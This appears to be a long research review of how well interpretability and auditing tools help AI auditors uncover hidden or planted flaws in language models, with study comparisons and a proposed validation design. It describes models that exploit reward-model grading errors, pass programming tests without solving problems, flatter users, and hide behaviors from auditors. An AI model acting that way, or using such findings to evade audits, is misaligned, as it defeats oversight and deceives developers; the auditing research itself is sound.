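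Tools also distracted agents. Agents with Petri's summaries questioned the model about a third as often as agents without them, and half of the agents with summaries used their questions to test ideas from the summaries, such as whether the model wanted to preserve itself. Agents with ordinary chat found a model's concern for animal welfare in 60 of 64 audits, while agents with Petri found it in only 37. But Petri helped agents find a model's tendency to agree with users who are wrong, which they found in 41 of 64 audits with Petri and 17 without it.

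The third explanation is that agents failed to turn good evidence into the right hypothesis. One model cheated on impossible programming problems by writing code that passed the tests without solving the problem. The sparse autoencoder showed features related to the input and output formats of competitive programming, but agents then asked general questions about puzzles and code. Another model became more enthusiastic as a conversation went on. Petri's summaries described this directly, but agents reported it as flattery.

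A stronger agent might avoid some of these mistakes, especially the failure to use a tool at all. Every audit in the paper used Haiku 4.5, a small model even in 2025. Sheshadri and colleagues expect that the gap may narrow as agents improve. Rerunning the audits with a leading model would show how much of the gap is due to the tools and how much to the auditor. The measured uplift might also shrink, because a better auditor would find more of the behaviors by chatting.

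### What natural language autoencoders added

Fraser-Taliente and colleagues used a stronger auditor, Claude Sonnet 4.6, in a version of Anthropic's auditing game because it had no knowledge of the paper describing the game. In audits where agents could not search the training data, Anthropic reported success rates of 12% to 15% with a natural language autoencoder and under 3% without one.

In a typical success, the agent asked for a recipe, noticed the chocolate and applied the autoencoder to the reply. The autoencoder's descriptions linked the chocolate to known errors in the grading system. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues found no significant increase in the number of odd behaviors agents discovered. The tool mainly helped agents explain behavior they had already seen.

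The grading rules make it hard to tell whether the tool suggested that explanation or only supplied proof of it. A report succeeded only if it showed that the model knew its odd habits exploited documented errors. An agent without the tool or the training data might suspect this but would have little way to show it. The researchers had also added a rule that gave credit for evidence from inside the model, because the previous grader had undervalued such evidence. They checked the grader against their own verdicts on 22 reports and then left it unchanged. A second score for naming the right cause, even without proof, would show how much of the uplift came from ideas the tool suggested.

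A language model processes text in a series of layers, and the researchers' knowledge of the flaw also influenced which layer they used to train the autoencoder. They trained it on a layer where earlier research on this model had located a feature for grading errors. Autoencoders trained on a later layer often mentioned individual habits but not the errors behind them. An auditor facing an unknown flaw would not know which layer to choose, so the 12% to 15% may be optimistic.

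Sparse autoencoders did not reliably help in this experiment. Bricken and colleagues had found that agents could succeed with a sparse autoencoder trained on the flawed model's own data, but failed when the autoencoder's training data left out the documents describing the grading errors. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues worried that the successful version had worked mainly as a complicated search engine for those documents. To rule this out, they trained both kinds of autoencoder on general data.

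Agents did better when they could search only the data from the first stage of training than when they could search all of it. They tended to assume the flaw came from later training and looked there first, which evidently hurt them more than having less data. With only the early data, they often searched for "reward model" and found the documents almost immediately. The natural language autoencoder gave no benefit in that setup.

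### Stated claims about natural behavior

Karvonen and colleagues gave AI auditors a recognition task instead. Their automated system, CHIVE, looks for unexpected behavior in a model's replies to ordinary prompts and then edits the prompts to find the cause. For example, when Gemma 3 27B, an open model from Google, explained code that generates random numbers, it got the range wrong in 26 of 30 replies, apparently because the code used the misleading names "max" and "min". Renaming them "a" and "b" reduced this to 1 of 30.

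An auditor then saw the original conversation and a claim that this edit would change how often the error occurred. It estimated the probability that the claim was true, either from the conversation alone or with up to five uses of a tool. The table shows how often auditors rated a random true claim about Gemma above a random false one. Guessing would give 50%.

| Auditor | Conversation only | Activation oracle | Natural language autoencoder | Sparse autoencoder |
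|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 81.4% | 81.0% | 80.8% | 81.2% |
| GPT-5.5 | 81.9% | 81.0% | 81.2% | 80.9% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 79.3% | 78.4% | 65.4% | 74.6% |

No tool helped any auditor, and two tools made Gemini perform worse. Karvonen and colleagues also had Claude Fable 5 spend a night improving the instructions and settings for each tool, but the tools still didn't help. A weak auditor is therefore unlikely to explain this result.

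The tools did change some of the auditors' answers. The natural language autoencoder changed Opus 4.8's answer on 16% of true claims and 10% of false ones, usually to "this edit will have no effect". With the tool, Opus 4.8's accuracy fell from 73% to 63% on true claims and rose from 74% to 81% on false ones. It became more skeptical but no better at telling true claims from false ones, as measured by d′ from signal detection theory (1.26 without the tool and 1.21 with it).

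The descriptions nearly always mentioned both the part of the prompt in question and the behavior, but the auditor already knew both from the claim. The descriptions explicitly linked the two as cause and effect for only 3 of 479 true claims. Weaker clues appeared for 47% of true claims and 30% of false ones, but they added almost nothing to what the auditor could infer from the conversation.

Some descriptions were misleading. In one case, Gemma looked up a streaming channel called "xqc" that the user had never mentioned. It had copied the name from the default setting of an unrelated tool. The autoencoder's descriptions were about famous streamers, so the auditor wrongly concluded that changing the default would make no difference. Without the descriptions, the auditor had leaned toward the right answer.

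### Format, natural behavior or read-only access

All three kinds of tool had helped in earlier auditing games, so the lack of uplift needs an explanation. The experiments differ in several ways at once:

| | AuditBench | Audit with a natural language autoencoder | CHIVE |
|---|---|---|---|
| Behavior | Planted | Planted | Natural |
| Task | Name the behavior in ten guesses | Report the cause and related behaviors | Judge a stated claim |
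| Can question the model | Yes | Yes | No |
| Auditor | Haiku 4.5 | Sonnet 4.6 | Opus 4.8 and others |
| Uplift from internal tools | Depends on the model and tool | At least 9 points without training data | None |

The format could explain the difference. If a tool helps mainly by suggesting a topic, that benefit disappears when the question already names the topic. In the regulation case, the autoencoder's features pointed agents to AI policy as a topic to ask about. An auditor judging the claim "this model is more critical of laws about AI than of other laws" would not need that suggestion. The suggestive images in the two-step model showed no uplift on a recognition test for the same reason.

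Karvonen and colleagues emphasize the second difference, between natural behavior and planted behavior, which leaves telltale traces in the activations. AuditBench provides some indirect support, because the uplift from internal tools disappeared when the researchers changed only how they trained the models.

Read-only access may also matter. Agents in AuditBench could follow up on a vague clue by questioning the model, and in the regulation case they had to. CHIVE's auditors could not try any edits. Karvonen and colleagues had good reason for this rule, since an auditor who could edit the prompt could find the answer by running the experiment. But the rule also prevents auditors from testing what a tool suggests, which is the usual next step.

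The existing results can't separate these explanations, but researchers could do so by changing one condition at a time. They could write claims about AuditBench's models, such as "saying that the user works at Anthropic makes the feedback more positive", and have auditors who can't question the model judge them with and without tools. If the tools helped, that would suggest that the important difference was whether the flaws were planted. If they didn't, researchers could let auditors try a few edits other than the one in the claim. If the tools helped then, that would suggest that read-only access had been the problem. If they still didn't help, the format would be a more likely cause.

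Despite this result, the tools may still be useful in Anthropic's own audits. Karvonen and colleagues note that most behaviors in their test were fairly simple, such as a coding mistake, and that auditors in real audits often ask what a model believed instead of what would change its behavior. But they point out that most published examples from such audits do not compare the tool with simply reading the conversation.

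### Thinking of a hypothesis or choosing between them

The two groups disagree about what auditors find difficult. Sheshadri and colleagues argue that auditors can easily check a hypothesis against evidence but struggle to come up with the right one from many possibilities. Karvonen and colleagues reply that strong models can usually guess the right explanation, so auditors need more help telling hypotheses apart.

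Karvonen and colleagues base their reply on the four published cases in which two Claude models guessed causes from a description of the behavior. The published cause came first in 57 of the 80 lists of guesses and was among the first three in 74.

Two of the four cases are weak tests of whether a tool is needed to produce ideas. In the first, the cause was that a model plans its rhymes in advance. Researchers had already reported this for an older Claude model, so the guessing models may have read about it. In the second, a model kept giving a wrong answer that its own reasoning contradicted. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues had suspected a memorized answer before they used the autoencoder, so the idea did not come from the tool.

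They still think the tool is useful for producing hypotheses, because it describes an activation without being asked a question. In the case of the unexpected Russian replies, they doubt that anyone would have thought to ask the right question so early in the conversation. An activation oracle needs a question, and if asked "does the model think the user is Russian?", it could produce a plausible answer from the wording alone, so a cue can mislead a tool as well as an auditor.

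CHIVE's investigations offer broader support for the claim that strong models can propose causes. Its evaluation data for Gemma includes 1,408 investigations. In each, Claude Opus 4.6 looked for the cause of a natural behavior by editing prompts, usually 10 to 15 times, without any tool that reads activations. Karvonen and colleagues kept only explanations that a judge rated at least 8 out of 10, so the agent's failure rate can't be determined from this count. They also warn that many of the explanations are probably incomplete or partly wrong.

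Testing many guesses is cheap when the cause is in the prompt. An investigation cost about $0.96 in fees for the investigating model, or 6 to 10 cents per edit, so testing 100 guesses would cost roughly $6 to $10, plus the cost of running the audited model. An auditor with a visible behavior and an editable cause can therefore do without a tool that picks the best guess. Such a tool would be most valuable for questions that no edit can settle, such as whether a model privately suspected it was being tested.

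The evidence for the opposing claim is harder to interpret. An agent that reported flattery after reading about growing enthusiasm may never have thought of the right description, or may have rejected it. In March 2026, Sheshadri and colleagues described agents that saw the planted behavior but dismissed it as incidental. The agents kept research logs, so someone could count how often the right behavior appeared in a log but not among the final ten guesses.

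Neither benchmark can measure both the difficulty of producing a hypothesis and the difficulty of choosing between hypotheses. In AuditBench, one right guess out of ten is enough, so agents lose little by failing to choose. In CHIVE, the question includes the hypothesis, so auditors never have to produce one.

The two groups also study different tasks. The guessing test began with a known symptom, whereas an agent in AuditBench starts with a model that may look entirely normal. One model gave Anthropic's researchers only positive feedback. Agents with ordinary chat rarely discovered this because they had no reason to claim to work at Anthropic. None of the internal tools helped. When agents had the model write batches of user messages, some of the invented users said they were Anthropic researchers. The agents then compared how the model treated people from different companies, and found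 the behavior in 15 of 16 audits of one version and 14 of 16 of another.

Once agents could see what the model was doing, they could usually name it, although they mistook growing enthusiasm for flattery. They reliably identified actual flattery and self-promotion without any tool, because both appear in ordinary replies. For behavior that nobody has observed, the main difficulty seems to be thinking of a situation that would reveal it. This is a problem of producing hypotheses, as Sheshadri and colleagues argue, but the hypotheses are about where to look, and guessing causes from a description does not test that skill.

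A direct test would be to tell a strong model only that a flaw exists, ask it for 100 guesses, and count how many of AuditBench's 14 behaviors appear among them. If most did, auditors would mainly need an efficient way to check long lists. If few did, a tool that only pointed to the right topic would be valuable, even if it had no effect on how well auditors judged stated claims.

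## Testing whether a format predicts the discovery of unknown flaws

A test format has predictive validity for audits if the tools that score well on it later help auditors find unknown flaws. None of the tool studies discussed so far measured this. Casper and colleagues scored nine tools on an eight-option survey, and Sheshadri and colleagues scored tools in full audits of planted behaviors. Neither group then tested whether the higher-scoring tools helped auditors find more unknown flaws in ordinary models.

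Open-ended tests plausibly predict the results of real audits better than multiple-choice tests do, but the evidence is indirect. It comes mostly from studies that measured the same tools in both an easier and a more realistic way.

People who design charts face a similar choice when they test them. They can set a task, such as finding the highest value, or let people explore the data and record what they notice. North, Saraiya and Duca (2011), in *A comparison of benchmark task and insight evaluation methods for information visualization*, evaluated visualizations by both methods. Audit researchers could copy that design, but even perfect agreement between the two tests would not show that either one predicts what analysts discover in their own work. To learn that, researchers have to study analysts using the tools in that work.

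### A simplified task that missed a difference

*Proxy Tasks and Subjective Measures Can Be Misleading in Evaluating Explainable AI* (Buçinca, Lin and colleagues, 2020) compared a simplified task with the real task it stood for. Participants saw 24 photographs of meals, and a simulated AI judged whether fat made up more than a certain share of each meal's nutrients. The AI explained its answers either by showing four similar meals or by listing the ingredients it had recognized.

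In the simplified task, 183 people predicted what the AI would answer. In the real task, another group made their own decision about the fat, and 65 of them saw the AI's recommendation with an explanation. Everyone who saw explanations saw both kinds.

| | Similar meals | Lists of ingredients |
|---|---|---|
| Predicted the AI's answer correctly | 64% | 64% |
| Made the right decision when the AI was right | 78% | 81% |
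| Made the right decision when the AI was wrong | 63% | 48% |
| Preferred this explanation after the simplified task | 62% | 38% |
| Preferred this explanation after the real task | 37% | 63% |

The simplified task gave no reason to choose one explanation over the other. In the real task, people caught the AI's mistakes significantly more often when they saw similar meals, even though most preferred the lists. The average score on the real task also hid this difference, because the AI was wrong on only a quarter of the questions. Auditors look for mistakes, so they would care most about those questions.

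Both tasks had yes-or-no answers, so this experiment does not show that answer options caused the difference. Buçinca and colleagues suspect that it came from what people paid attention to. People had to study the explanation to predict the AI's answer, but they could skim or ignore it when deciding about the fat. The same problem could affect the eight-option survey by Casper and colleagues, since nothing in a real audit forces the auditor to look at the images. Some of the AI agents in AuditBench hardly used their tools.

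A smaller study by the same researchers suggests that even recording people's thoughts can change the result. Eleven people did the real task while thinking aloud, and eight of them preferred the similar meals, as people had in the simplified task. Talking probably made them examine the explanations more closely. Asking auditors to log their hypotheses could have the same effect, which researchers could check by having a random half work without a log.

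Buçinca and colleagues repeated both experiments and got the same main results. But they compared only two kinds of explanation, which is too few to estimate how well scores on one task predict scores on another.

### The same data error as an open question and a yes-or-no question

Two research groups used different formats to test how well people detect the same planted error. In *Interpreting Interpretability*, Kaur, Nori and colleagues (2020) gave 11 data scientists a model that predicted whether a person earned more than $50,000 a year. The researchers had damaged the training data in several ways, such as changing the age of 10% of the high earners to 38, the average age in the data, to imitate a common way of filling in missing values. The model's predictions therefore jumped at age 38.

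Each participant had one of two tools that chart how inputs such as age affect the predictions. A generalized additive model (GAM) adds up a separate effect for each input, so a program can chart each effect directly. SHAP works with more complex models and estimates how much each input contributed to a prediction. Participants answered questions in their own words, including one about the relationship between age and income.

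Only four of the 11 participants expressed any confusion or suspicion about age, or a need for more testing, although the question pointed them to the correct column. One participant noticed the effect at age 38 and wasn't sure of the reason, but concluded that it made sense. The study had no group without a tool, so it can't show whether the tools helped.

In *Use-Case-Grounded Simulations for Explanation Evaluation*, Chen, Johnson and colleagues (2022) made detecting the error a yes-or-no question. They made many versions of the data, some with the error and some without, and trained a model on each. Crowdworkers practiced on 15 cases, with feedback after every five, and then judged 15 more. Each group had 20 people.

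| What crowdworkers saw | Correct answers | Margin of error (95%) |
|---|---|---|
| SHAP | 67.4% | ±11.5 points |
| GAM | 64.4% | ±7.2 points |
| LIME, another tool that scores inputs | 48.0% | ±5.4 points |
| Predictions only | 40.7% | ±5.2 points |

SHAP and GAM scored 27 and 24 points higher than predictions alone. Some of that difference may be due to an unusually low-scoring control group. If half of the cases contained the error, random guessing would have scored 50%, and SHAP beat that by only 17 points.

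The 67% from this test and the four out of 11 from the earlier one measure different skills. The crowdworkers had practiced finding one particular error and could score points by guessing, while the data scientists had to become suspicious of a chart that nobody had told them was wrong. Together, the results suggest that the charts contain usable evidence of the error, but that professionals often see such evidence without questioning it, which a yes-or-no test would not reveal.

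Kaur and colleagues also ran a survey in which the same 197 people answered both multiple-choice and open-ended questions. The multiple-choice questions tested whether people could read the charts, for instance by naming the third most important input. The researchers checked the open-ended answers for any suspicion about the data or the model. People using GAM read the charts significantly more accurately than people using SHAP, but they were not significantly more likely to voice a suspicion. The yes-or-no test by Chen and colleagues also found no significant difference between the two tools. GAM therefore led to higher multiple-choice scores but had no clear advantage for finding problems.

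Few survey participants voiced any suspicion, so the survey could have missed a modest difference. For about half of the participants, the researchers rearranged the labels so that the least important inputs appeared to be the most important. These participants had less confidence in the model, but they were not significantly more likely to write down a suspicion or to advise against using it.

The multiple-choice scores did reveal something about individuals. People who read the charts more accurately rated the model as less ready for use, which was the right judgment because its data were damaged. A test can therefore help identify careful auditors even if it doesn't show which tool will make auditors more careful. The analysis of individuals was exploratory, but it fits the earlier evidence from exams, which supports multiple choice for ranking people more than for judging tools.

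### Chatbots that did well until people used them

*Reliability of LLMs as medical assistants for the general public* (Bean, Payne and colleagues, 2026) tested a different kind of tool on a much larger group. In 2024, the study asked 1,298 people in Britain to imagine having the symptoms in one or two of ten medical scenarios. Three groups each used a different chatbot (GPT-4o, Llama 3 or Command R+), and a control group used whatever they would normally use at home, mostly internet searches. Current models are far more capable, so the results are now mainly useful as evidence about testing methods.

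When the researchers gave the chatbots the full scenario, the chatbots named at least one relevant condition in 94.9% of cases. People using the same chatbots named one in fewer than 34.5% of cases and did significantly worse than the control group.

The chatbots mentioned a relevant condition in 66% to 73% of conversations, well below their score with the full scenario. In 16 of the 30 conversations that the researchers read closely, the person's opening message left out important details. People also failed to pick out the good suggestions. The chatbots suggested an average of 2.21 conditions per conversation, and 34% of these were relevant. Of the conditions in people's final answers, 39% were relevant, hardly better than if they had chosen from the suggestions at random.

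The participants listed possible conditions in their own words and chose what to do from five options, ranging from self-care to calling an ambulance. The chatbots made the free answers worse but made no significant difference to the five-option answers, so a study with only the five-option question would have missed the harm. However, deciding what to do is a different problem from naming an illness, so the difference in results may not be due to the answer format.

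Bean and colleagues then checked whether an ordinary benchmark could have predicted these failures. They took 236 multiple-choice exam questions about the same conditions and compared each chatbot's score with its users' results, scenario by scenario. The two were largely uncorrelated, and in several cases a chatbot scored above 80% on the exam questions while its users scored below 20%.

Of the studies here, this one comes closest to measuring the missing correlation between recognition scores and later success. However, the chatbots took the exam without users, whereas in a multiple-choice audit study people interpret the tool's output. The result is therefore stronger evidence against testing a tool without its users than against giving those users a list of options. The 30 comparisons show that exam scores did not predict which scenarios would go badly, but they involved only three chatbots,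 which is too few to show whether exam scores can predict which chatbot will help people most.

The researchers also had a language model play the patient and consult the chatbots, but this did not solve the problem. The simulated patients named a relevant condition in 60.7% of cases, much more often than real people did, and their scores on individual scenarios had no clear relationship with real people's scores. Researchers who test tools with AI agents should therefore be cautious about applying the results to human auditors. This concern mostly disappears if AI agents will also do the auditing in real use.

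### Whether planted flaws can stand in for natural ones

Even if success on one task predicts success on another, an audit study also relies on the assumption that success at finding planted flaws predicts success at finding natural ones, even though planting a flaw can leave telltale traces in a model's activations.

Minder, Dumas and colleagues (2025), in *Narrow Finetuning Leaves Clearly Readable Traces in Activation Differences*, measured how much these traces reveal about 33 language models retrained on narrow topics, such as false facts about baking cakes or risky financial advice. They ran each retrained model and its original on 10,000 samples of unrelated web text and subtracted the original's activations from the retrained model's. They averaged the differences for each of the first five tokens, then translated the averages into words or added them to the model's activations while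 it generated text.

The differences revealed the topic of the retraining even though the web text was unrelated to it. One model had been retrained to favor cats. When the researchers asked it for a joke about a barista and a quantum physicist, adding the difference produced a reply about "cozy cat coffee".

An AI agent that had this tool and could ask the models up to five questions identified the broad purpose of the retraining for 91% of the models. The best agent without the tool did so for 39%, even though it could ask 50 questions, so the uplift was 52 points. When Minder and colleagues applied the tool to models with broad chat training, however, they found little or no trace of what the models had learned.

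They suspect that the trace is a form of overfitting. The training examples all share one topic, so the model can do better on them by representing that topic all the time. An experiment supports this explanation. Removing the average difference from the activations made three models worse at predicting their retraining texts and made two of them better at predicting unrelated text. The third model's activations had changed so much that the test on unrelated text was inconclusive.

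The researchers also mixed unrelated text into the retraining data. With one unrelated sample for every ten about the topic, the trace became much weaker. With equal amounts of each, no agent averaged more than 2 on a five-point scale, where 2 meant naming only the broad topic. Some models also learned the false facts less well, so a weaker flaw may explain part of the drop.

In *The Model Organism Lottery*, Szablewski, Konar-Steenberg and colleagues (2026) controlled for the strength of the flaw. They made 61 models, each with one of three planted behaviors: believing false facts about baking, favoring Italian food, or bringing up submarines in military discussions. They used seven training methods and adjusted each so that models with the same behavior showed it about equally often. They tried to uncover the behaviors with four explanation tools.

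The results varied widely with the training method, and a method that hid one behavior well could leave another easy to find. Mixing in an equal amount of unrelated data did not reliably make behaviors harder to find. In eight comparisons using an activation oracle, the behavior became harder to find in two, easier in two, and changed little in four. Submarine models trained on synthetic data were harder to interpret than those trained on existing text, although they mentioned submarines just as often.

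Two methods usually produced harder tests. The first builds the behavior into the data for a normal stage of the model's training instead of adding it afterwards. This is probably closer to how a natural flaw arises, but it requires access to the original training data. The second, distillation, is easier and trains another model on the first model's replies so that it learns the behavior. The activation oracle led to the right answer 16.3% of the time across the distilled models, compared with 41.1% across the models trained directly.

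These experiments tested only planted, harmless behaviors in small models with about a billion parameters, so they can't show how hard natural flaws are to find. They do show that the success rate on planted flaws depends heavily on how researchers plant them, so that rate isn't a good estimate of the success rate in a real audit.

A developer choosing between tools could tolerate inflated success rates as long as the best tool on planted flaws was also the best on natural ones. Szablewski and colleagues measured their four tools on different scales, so their results don't show whether the ranking changes. *Auditing LLMs for Hidden Behaviors using Model Diffing* (2026) gives a reason to think it might. It tested a tool that isolates the largest change retraining made to a model's weights. On the AuditBench models, this tool did much better than earlier methods when the models had learned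 their behavior from documents, but hardly better than the baseline when they had learned it from conversations.

Like the tool by Minder and colleagues, this one needs the original model for comparison, which real auditors may not have. Szablewski and colleagues generally got their best results when they could make this comparison.

### A study that would measure predictive validity

To find out which format predicts success in real audits, researchers need to test a set of tools in every format and then use the same tools on models whose flaws nobody has listed. The study could run as follows:

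1. The researchers fix the version, settings and instructions of each tool, and keep them the same until the end.
2. They score each tool on the same planted flaws in several formats, including stated claims, eight options and free answers. They use several planting methods, include some sound models, and give each format a control group without a tool.
3. They publish the ranking of the tools that each format produces, before anyone starts the next step.
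4. New auditors, randomly assigned to a tool or to no tool, examine several ordinary models for a fixed time and report any flaws they find.
5. People who don't know which tool an auditor used test each reported flaw on the model and merge duplicates.
6. The researchers calculate how many more verified flaws auditors found with each tool than without one, and correlate this with the tool's uplift in each format.

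Publishing the rankings first prevents the researchers from later choosing the format or scoring method that happens to match the final result. The audited models should be new, because AI auditors may have read about the flaws of older ones. Flaws that were already public should not count as discoveries.

The number of auditors matters less than the number of tools. A study with 1,000 auditors and three tools can measure each tool very precisely, but it has only three points from which to estimate the correlation. Eight tools are still too few. To get a 95% interval for a correlation r based on n tools, a researcher can transform it to

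z = ½ ln((1 + r)/(1 − r))

which has a standard error of about 1/√(n − 3). For a correlation of 0.7 over eight tools, z is 0.87 and the standard error is 0.45, so the interval for z runs from −0.01 to 1.74. Converting back gives a correlation between −0.01 and 0.94. The format might be an excellent predictor or no use at all. With 20 tools, the interval would narrow to between 0.37 and 0.87.

Showing that one format predicts better than another is even harder. Suppose free answers had a correlation of 0.9 with real discoveries across eight tools, and multiple choice had a correlation of 0.5. The 95% confidence intervals would run from 0.53 to 0.98 for free answers and from −0.32 to 0.89 for multiple choice, so much of the apparent advantage could be luck.

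The study should include tools of several kinds, along with simple alternatives such as a search engine for the training data or a program that writes varied prompts. If ten of the 20 tools were versions of the same autoencoder, they would tend to succeed and fail together, so they would provide much less information than ten different tools.

Each tool's score also needs to be reasonably precise, because random error weakens the correlation. If repeating the tests and the audits would each give scores that correlate 0.8 with the first set, a true correlation of 0.7 would appear as about 0.56. The audits are the more likely source of error. If auditors using one tool find nine verified flaws, chance could easily change that number by three in either direction. Auditing more models would help more than repeating the same audits, since a tool may happen to suit one model.

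AI agents make a study of this size feasible. Testing twenty tools and a control group 16 times on each of ten models would require 3,360 audits, fewer than Sheshadri and colleagues ran for four tools. Verification would probably be the bottleneck. Researchers who want to apply the results to human auditors should repeat part of the study with them.

The researchers should also report how many new flaws a developer would have found by using the top-scoring tool from each format. The correlation doesn't show this, because a format with a modest correlation may still rank the best tool first, and one with a high correlation may only separate terrible tools from acceptable ones. If the top tool on multiple choice finds four new flaws and the top tool on free answers finds nine, a developer who relied on multiple choice would find five fewer.

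### Estimating how many flaws remain unfound

With natural flaws, researchers know how many the auditors found but not how many they missed. The proposed study tests all the tools on the same models, so researchers can compare the tools without knowing the total number of flaws. But a developer deciding whether to release a model also needs to know whether an audit found most of the flaws or only a few.

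Ecologists have a similar problem when they count fish in a lake. They catch some fish, mark them and put them back. If half the fish in a second catch have marks, the first catch probably contained about half the fish in the lake. This method, called capture-recapture, also works for two teams that audit the same model separately.

Suppose one team finds 12 verified flaws, another finds 10, and six of these are the same. The second team found half of the first team's flaws (6 of 12). If it also found half of all the flaws, its 10 flaws imply a total of about 20:

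total ≈ (12 × 10)/6 = 20

The teams found 16 different flaws between them (12 + 10 − 6), so about four remain undiscovered. With numbers this small, the estimated total has a standard error of about three flaws, so 16 or 25 would also be plausible.

The calculation assumes that the teams work independently. If they share ideas, they will find more of the same flaws, and the estimate will be too low. The findings of two teams that use the same tool may also overlap too much, because neither team will find flaws that the tool can't reveal. If their tools have opposite strengths, their findings can overlap too little, which makes the estimate too high.

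The method also assumes that all flaws are equally easy to find, which is rarely true. Suppose a model has 10 obvious flaws, each of which a team has a 90% chance of finding, and 30 obscure ones, each with a 5% chance. On average, each team would find 10.5 flaws, and the two teams would share about 8.2. The formula would estimate a total of about 13 or 14 flaws, when the model has 40. A low estimate of the remaining flaws is therefore weak evidence that a model is safe to release, especially if someone has deliberately hidden a flaw.

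False alarms, by contrast, raise the estimate. If two of the unshared flaws from each team in the first example were not real, the correct estimate would be (10 × 8)/6, or about 13 flaws instead of 20. Researchers therefore have to verify the reports before calculating the estimate. They also have to decide when two reports describe the same flaw, because treating "flatters users" and "praises bad work" as different flaws reduces the overlap and raises the estimate. The model must also stay the same between the two audits, so a developer should not fix the flaws the first team found until the second team has finished.
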